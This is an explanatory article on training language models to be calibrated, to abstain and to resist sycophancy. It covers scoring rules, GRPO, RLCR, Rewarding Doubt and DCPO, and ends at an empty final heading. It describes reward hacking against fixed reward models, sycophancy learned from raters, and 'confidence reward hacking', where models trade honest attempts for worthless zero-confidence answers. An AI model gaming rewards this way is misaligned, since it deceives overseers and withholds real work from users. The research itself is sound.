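# Training language models to be calibrated, to abstain and to resist sycophancy

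## What calibration, abstention and sycophancy are, and how language models are trained

Developers try to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be calibrated, to abstain and to resist sycophancy. All three properties concern how a model behaves when an answer may be wrong. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that abstains well declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and a model that resists sycophancy keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Developers can train for each property directly, but they can also weaken it by accident, because the most common scoring methods reward confident guesses and agreeable replies.

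### Four terms, and why they come apart

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. Her calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain.

Abstention is declining to answer. A pharmacist who does not know whether two medicines interact, and tells the customer so, abstains.

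Sycophancy is shifting an answer or judgement, without new evidence, towards what the listener seems to want. For example, a tutor says that 7 × 8 is 56, but when the pupil frowns and says he got 54, the tutor replies that 54 is also acceptable.

Motivated reasoning is building a justification for a conclusion favoured in advance. For example, someone who has put down a deposit on a house might read the surveyor's report and find a harmless explanation for every crack. In a language model, the favoured conclusion comes from earlier training, and the justification appears in the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

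A model can be calibrated, abstain when it is unsure, or resist sycophancy without doing the other two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model is also useless. The *Nature* version of that work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero, because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer. A calibrated model can also be sycophantic. It may give accurate probabilities on trivia questions and still praise a bad poem because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer at the first objection.

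Greater accuracy does not bring better calibration either. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the two did not go together across several leading models, and that models with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) could match much larger ones on calibration. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a plausible reason. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

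### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in stages, which affect its confidence differently. In pre-training, the network processes a large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This loss encourages calibrated probabilities. If the network systematically gave too much probability to some class of statements, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the excess. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

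Calibration at this stage has a price, and Kalai and colleagues put a lower bound on it. They imagine a second task, in which a classifier must sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, drawn half and half. Any language model can do this sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, and erroneous otherwise. The model's own rate of producing errors, err, then obeys

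$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. Take birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is tiny, and after pre-training δ is usually small as well. A birthday that never appeared in the training text follows no pattern, so the sorting goes badly and errors must follow. In a simplified setting Kalai and colleagues turn this into a figure: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. Country capitals, which occur over and over, cause almost no trouble.

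The bound applies only to calibrated, pre-trained models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not be subject to it. Later stages of training could therefore, in principle, remove these falsehoods, which are called hallucinations. Explaining why they haven't requires a further argument.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write or select good answers to sample requests, and the network continues training to predict the next word, now on those answers. It learns the form of a helpful reply, including the phrase "I don't know" where the examples contain it. But the people who write the examples cannot see which facts this network lacks. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate, then raised it.

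The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, writes answers, each answer is scored, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and what the model learns depends on where it comes from.

Developers train most of a chatbot's conversational behavior with a reward model. Human raters (or another AI) compare pairs of responses, and the reward model, a separate network, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If developers do not update the reward model while they train the chatbot (the policy), it is called a fixed reward model, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors throughout training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting such errors, without doing the task better. A reward model also learns its raters' biases. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters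 often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer responses that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy.

A judge is an ordinary language model, used in place of the specially trained network, that is prompted to assess whether a response is good or correct. This is cheap and flexible, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that judges favour long answers and miss subtle factual mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers even in mathematics. Some training set-ups add a critic, a model that argues against or comments on another model's response.

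A program computes a verifiable reward without relying on anyone's opinion. It compares the answer with a known correct one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Flattery therefore can't raise the reward, but in this simple form a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both get 0.

### How GRPO compares answers

Much recent training with verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A raw reward of 1 means little by itself, since a right answer to an easy question is no achievement. GRPO therefore samples a group of answers to the same question and marks each one against the rest of its group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

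$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the words of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with limits on how far one step can move the model. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would get about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. When all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

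Now suppose two of the eight answers are "I don't know", five are wrong guesses and one is a lucky guess. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the lucky guess gets +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages the two honest "I don't know" answers as strongly as the five wrong guesses. If no guess had been lucky, all eight rewards would have been zero, and nothing would have moved the model towards abstaining.

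### Measuring confidence on ten answers

A hypothetical model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are correct, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are correct.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
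| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The upper five have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The lower five have 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.15, and the model is overconfident in both bins. (With five answers in a bin, a single changed outcome moves the accuracy by 20 points, so real studies need many more.)

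The Brier score is the average of the last column: the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Here it is 0.225, and lower is better. It belongs to the proper scoring rules, scores whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

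$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The number the model states does not affect the term p(1−p). The other term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the best expected score by stating its probability honestly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would give 0.5 on average. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

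A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the others. Suppose the same model states 60% confidence in all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE falls to zero, but its AUROC drops to 0.5 and its Brier score worsens to 0.24. Its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to double-check, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

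When some questions go unanswered, coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Answering all ten questions gives coverage of 100% and risk of 40%. Withholding the five answers at 60% lowers coverage to 50% and risk to 20%. In selective answering, the model still answers every question, and a filter outside it withholds some of the answers. A model can also learn to abstain by itself.

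### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy, the main score benchmarks usually report, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' central claim about the later stages of training is that this scoring makes guessing the best strategy. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average. The model in the table scores 6 if it answers every question and 4 if it withholds its five weaker answers.

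Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a bias in the scores carries over to the models. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this all-or-nothing grading. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with some factual errors would score 5 or 6.

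This link between leaderboard and model is an inference, since the paper has no experiment that trains one model on each kind of score and compares them. It still seems plausible. When a developer uses the right-or-wrong check itself as the training reward, as in the GRPO example above, the reward creates the same pressure without a leaderboard.

### The threshold penalty

Their remedy is to charge for errors, at a rate tied to a confidence threshold t, and to tell the model the rate. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). An answer with chance p of being right then has the expected score

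$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiply by 1−t and this becomes p(1−t) − (1−p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering pays exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At 75% answering and abstaining score the same on average. The model in the table now scores 6 − 12 = −6 if it answers everything and 4 − 3 = +1 if it gives only its five stronger answers.

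Calibration also affects the score. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, an error loses 1 point. The model states 60% confidence in its weaker answers, which is above the threshold, so it gives them and scores 6 − 4 = 2. But it is overconfident, since only 40% of those answers are right, and it would have scored 4 − 1 = 3 by withholding them.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice because a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence by comparison. When the penalty is unstated, a model that often abstains scores best under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains scores best under others. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best under all of them, by answering or abstaining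 according to the confidence threshold each penalty implies. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it does not require the model to output a probability. Researchers have since used related scores as training rewards. Some reward accurate confidence, and others are ternary, with separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

### The evidence from OpenAI's models

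OpenAI illustrated the argument on 5 September 2025 with two of its models from that year and SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. At the 3-point penalty, per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 78 = −56 and o4-mini scores 24 − 225 = −201. Both scores are far below zero, which a model would get by always abstaining. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, answering only 48% of the questions, 26 of every 48 answers were wrong, a risk of 54%.

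For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. So GPT-5-mini was less accurate under the first prompt because it abstained so often, and adding one instruction removed the deficit.

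They also tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a safeguard. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives average scores per question for prompts that did not include a scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with safeguard | Score at penalty 1, plain | Score at penalty 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
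| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Judging by accuracy alone would lead a developer to reject the safeguard for all four models, even though it improves every model's score when each error loses as little as one point. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard helped at each penalty tested, though at a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers used a different procedure that picks the better of two answers. The most telling result may be that all four models scored below zero when they answered without the safeguard at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points. In all but one case, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely.

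### Replies to the argument

The best-known objection, which does not dispute the arithmetic, comes from Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield. In an essay in The Conversation, reported in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that estimating uncertainty takes more computing. The first point is a prediction about customers. If it is right, companies face pressure towards confident answers that no change to benchmarks would remove. The second has some support in the *Nature* experiment, where the safeguard calls the model three times instead of once.

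Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model that adjusts well to stated penalties may still misjudge how much a mistake matters in an ordinary question. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no place for a hedged guess, which a knowledgeable person would often give.

People also disagree about what "hallucination" means, as InfoQ (2025) noted in its report on the preprint. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, while OpenAI says on its page that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These claims appear to conflict because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when an answer exists, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only plausible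 falsehoods.

*The System Hallucination Scale*, in the same survey of causes, lists human raters' preference for agreement separately from accuracy scoring. The threshold penalty doesn't address this preference, because it requires a known correct answer to check against. A reward model trained on raters' preferences has no such answer, and can keep rewarding agreement however heavily benchmarks penalize errors.

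## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

The most direct way to train calibration is to have the model state a probability with every answer and to make the accuracy of that probability part of the reward. Researchers at MIT did this with a method they named reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took the usual verifiable reward and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence:

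$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. If the reward were c alone, the stated confidence would not affect it.

### Why the likeliest answer wins

Subtracting a Brier score looks risky. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Whether this pays depends on the expected reward. An answer with probability p of being right earns p for correctness on average, less the expected Brier score worked out earlier:

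$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when q equals p, which leaves p². Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. If the model states 70% confidence, it scores 0.49 on average. If it states 100%, it scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. Another answer with a 50% chance of being right scores at most 0.25, and the certainly wrong answer scores 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

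Squaring p also makes the reward for improving accuracy depend on how accurate the model already is. Raising the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. If the reward depended on correctness alone, each improvement would add 0.10. RLCR therefore always rewards greater accuracy, but only weakly on questions the model seldom gets right.

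### The MIT experiment

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

One training set came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 questions. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs, and for another third they removed both, so the model often had to guess. The other training set contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

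For comparison, they trained the same starting model on correctness alone and then asked it for its confidence. They also estimated that model's confidence in two ways without asking it. One used a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer was right. The other used a probe, a linear formula applied to the first model's internal activations. The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. "Unfamiliar" is the average over six other benchmarks of trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

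| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
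| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's figures are what one would expect if its stated confidence were always 100%. It gets 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score are both 0.37. Its AUROC is 0.50, equal to chance, and nearly all of its recorded confidences are between 90% and 100%.

RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and gave up less than one percentage point of accuracy. But a model that stated 62% for every answer would also have an ECE near zero, and its Brier score would be about 0.24. RLCR's is 0.21. Most of the improvement from 0.37 therefore comes from lowering confidence across the board, and a smaller part from telling good answers and bad ones apart. RLCR does do some of the latter, since its confidences spread over the whole range and its AUROC is 0.69. (The average probability that the correctness-only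 model gave to the tokens of its answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36.)

The results on unfamiliar tasks are arguably more important, because users' questions rarely resemble the training set. On these tasks, training only for correctness worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. The classifier's ECE was nearly as low, at 0.24, but it separated right from wrong answers less well and requires running a second large model. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model sometimes states high confidence in several answers that contradict each other.

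Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model write out its doubts. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers used fewer than half as many tokens.

### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

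On mathematics, models trained with the two methods were again almost equally accurate, at 72.9% for correctness only and 72.7% for RLCR. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But the classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10, and its AUROC was much better than RLCR's, at 0.78 compared with 0.67.

The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were generic and rarely mentioned a specific step of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore added a warm-up before the reinforcement learning, in which they used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08. On five unfamiliar benchmarks, the warm-up gave the best calibration of any method, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model.

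Most of the lost accuracy came from a formatting error, not from fine-tuning erasing the model's knowledge. An accuracy score can't distinguish the two, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently a habit from training on numerical problems. Adding one line to the prompt, warning the model not to insert numbers when a question has nothing to do with mathematics, brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

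### Confidence reward hacking

RLCR's reward discourages answers that are certain to be wrong, but small changes to the formula can make them the best choice. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model answers wrongly, or writes something like "Unknown", and states a confidence of zero because this earns more reward than an honest attempt.

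Every reward considered here gives exactly 0 to a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. Hacking therefore increases a model's expected reward whenever an honest attempt that states its true probability p of being correct would average less than 0.

With the Brier score alone and no reward for correctness, a model that answers with probability p of being right, and honestly states that confidence, earns −p(1−p) on average. This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so trying never earns more than giving up, which earns 0, and earns as much only when the answer is certain to be right.

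If the reward for correctness stays at 1 but the Brier term counts double, an honest attempt earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1−q) for a wrong one. Adding 1 for correctness makes an honest attempt worth

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is negative for p below about 0.65. In that range, the expected penalty from the logarithmic score is larger than the expected bonus for correctness, even when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

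| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.4 | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | Honest attempt, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness and log score | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

All four rewards encourage the model to state its confidence in its answer accurately. Three fail because the model also chooses the answer, and it can easily state its confidence accurately by choosing a worthless answer.

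### Models that gave up

Damani and colleagues had already seen the effect in extreme conditions. When they trained with the Brier score alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE was a perfect 0.00 and its accuracy was zero. In a toy task, they showed the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw or pass. A model trained on correctness and the log score passed almost every time and scored zero, while one trained with RLCR's reward predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with RLCR (59.5% against 62.1%).

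Tan and colleagues showed that the collapse also occurs on practical datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model related to the MIT group's, on four sets of questions and divided three of them by difficulty. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies. DeepMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, and "HotpotQA, gaps" has two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, gaps, easy | HotpotQA, gaps, hard | HotpotQA, full |
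|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

The middle of the table fits the theory well. On HotpotQA with gaps, the model trained with the doubled Brier term lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. With the log score, which has a higher threshold, it lost more at both levels. This selective collapse is harder to notice than total collapse. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could even rise during training while the model abandons some questions.

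The mathematics results fit this pattern less well. On hard BigMath problems, the model solved fewer than a third, well below the 50% threshold, but the doubled Brier term hardly changed its accuracy. Perhaps the model almost always solves some of these problems and almost never solves the rest, in which case giving up would gain little. On DeepMath, the same reward wiped out accuracy at every level of difficulty, although correctness-only training reached 53% on the easy problems. This may be because a model early in training is below the threshold on more problems, and once it stops attempting them it has no right answers to learn from. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking will occur.

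### What makes a reward safe

The remedy is a condition on the reward, which Tan and colleagues state for any pair of functions f and g, where f(q) is the reward for a right answer at confidence q and g(q) is the reward for a wrong one. Honesty must be optimal, so at every q between 0 and 1 the slopes of the two functions have to satisfy

$$q f'(q) + (1-q) g'(q) = 0$$

More confidence must also never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

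The last requirement prevents hacking by ensuring that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. An honest attempt with chance p of being right earns pf(p) + (1−p)g(p) on average. As p rises, this average changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because the honesty condition makes the terms containing the slopes of f and g cancel. This difference never shrinks as confidence grows, so if it is not negative at the lowest confidence, it is not negative anywhere.

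RLCR only just passes this test. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0, so any Brier weight above 1 would fail. With the doubled Brier term, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. With the log score, the reward for a right answer falls towards minus infinity as confidence approaches zero, so the log score passes if its weight is small enough and confidence has a minimum above zero. Tan and colleagues tested a weight of about 0.19, which passes the test for confidences above roughly 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

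Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty belongs to the same family. Suppose the model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. Then any weighted average of the penalty over all thresholds passes the test, and giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1−t) produces exactly RLCR's reward. RLCR can therefore be read as training the model on many thresholds at once, with low thresholds counting most.

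### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Rewards that pass the test can still penalize overstated and understated confidence differently. RLCR's penalty for misstating confidence is (q−p)², which is the same whether the model overstates or understates by a given amount. Tan and colleagues constructed alternatives that penalize one more heavily than the other and arranged them on a spectrum. Correctness-only training is at the overconfident end, because it does not penalize overstatement at all, and RLCR is in the middle. The reward at the underconfident end is q for a right answer and q + ln(1−q) for a wrong one.

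If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, this last reward is about 0.13 lower on average when the model states 90% instead of 70%, but only about 0.05 lower when it states 50%. Under RLCR, either error would lower the reward by 0.04. A model that cannot judge its chances exactly should therefore lean towards understating its confidence under this last reward.

Across three small models and four datasets, rewards closer to the underconfident end of the spectrum generally produced less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to produce output in the required format. A developer could use the spectrum to choose a reward that makes a model err in the safer direction for a given application, such as toward underconfidence in medicine.

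A reward can pass the test and still reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the reward at the underconfident end lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though hacking it brings no benefit. Tan and colleagues report that their safe rewards give largely similar accuracy to correctness-only training, but this result is a considerable exception.

### Rewarding only the confidence

A developer can also close the loophole by training only how the model states its confidence, not how it answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers the question. With that answer fixed, it then states its confidence in a separate step as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, clipped because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, using the same score without a reward for correctness destroyed accuracy,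 but here the model can't raise its score by giving a worse answer.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A trained probe did slightly better on ECE, at 0.019, and worse on AUROC, at 0.82. The pattern on ECE held for the four other models they tried, and on Qwen2.5-3B the probe's lead was large, 0.019 against 0.148. (That comparison is not quite fair, since the probe was judging answers of which 25% were right, and Rewarding Doubt answers of which 42% were.)

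The case for training the model itself depends more on how well the results transfer to new kinds of questions. On medical examination questions, which were not in the training data, Rewarding Doubt reduced ECE from 0.448 to 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe. On common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.293, no better than the 0.282 before training, although its AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

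Rewarding Doubt is suited to developers who want to keep a model's answers unchanged, whereas RLCR also improves the answers. Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches by taking a model they had trained only for correctness and training just its analysis and confidence with the Brier score. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that training only for correctness may leave too little variety in a model's outputs for later training to be effective. This seems plausible, since Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model and reached a much higher AUROC, though the two groups used different questions.

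### The cost in accuracy

On HotpotQA and school-level mathematics, RLCR was nearly as accurate as correctness-only training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a less favourable result on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American high-school contest. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its overconfidence. RLCR corrected much of this overconfidence but was noticeably less accurate than GRPO.

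Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making right answers more probable also raises its average confidence, while improving calibration requires lowering it. They prove that, under these assumptions, the updates for the two objectives oppose each other.

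The proof is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem that RLCR's reward is highest when the model is both accurate and calibrated, because the theorem concerns the best outcome and the proof concerns the steps of training. The proof does not show how large the effect should be. RLCR's weak incentive on questions the model seldom gets right might also contribute, since many competition problems are of this kind.

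Ma and colleagues respond with DCPO, a method that separates the objectives. The model reasons and answers, then states its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration applies only to the confidence tokens. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, DCPO trains both parts in the same run.

DCPO also changes the target for confidence, combining whether the individual answer is right with the share of right answers in its GRPO group. A single outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If two of the eight answers in a group are right, 25% is a steadier estimate. But that figure is the same for all eight answers, so training on it alone could not teach the model to be more confident in the two right ones.

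Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and exceeded that of RLCR by 4.3%. It reduced ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128. Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's calibration reward, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not a proper scoring rule, so honest confidence is not guaranteed to be optimal. This would be a serious flaw if confidence were compared with single outcomes, because for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the absolute difference is smallest on average when the model claims 100%. Averaging over the group reduces the problem, and the measured calibration is good, but DCPO lacks RLCR's theoretical guarantee.

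Other researchers have kept training for correctness and calibration together. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward, which combines correctness with a Brier score, and takes into account the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it states at the end.

### Several answers at once

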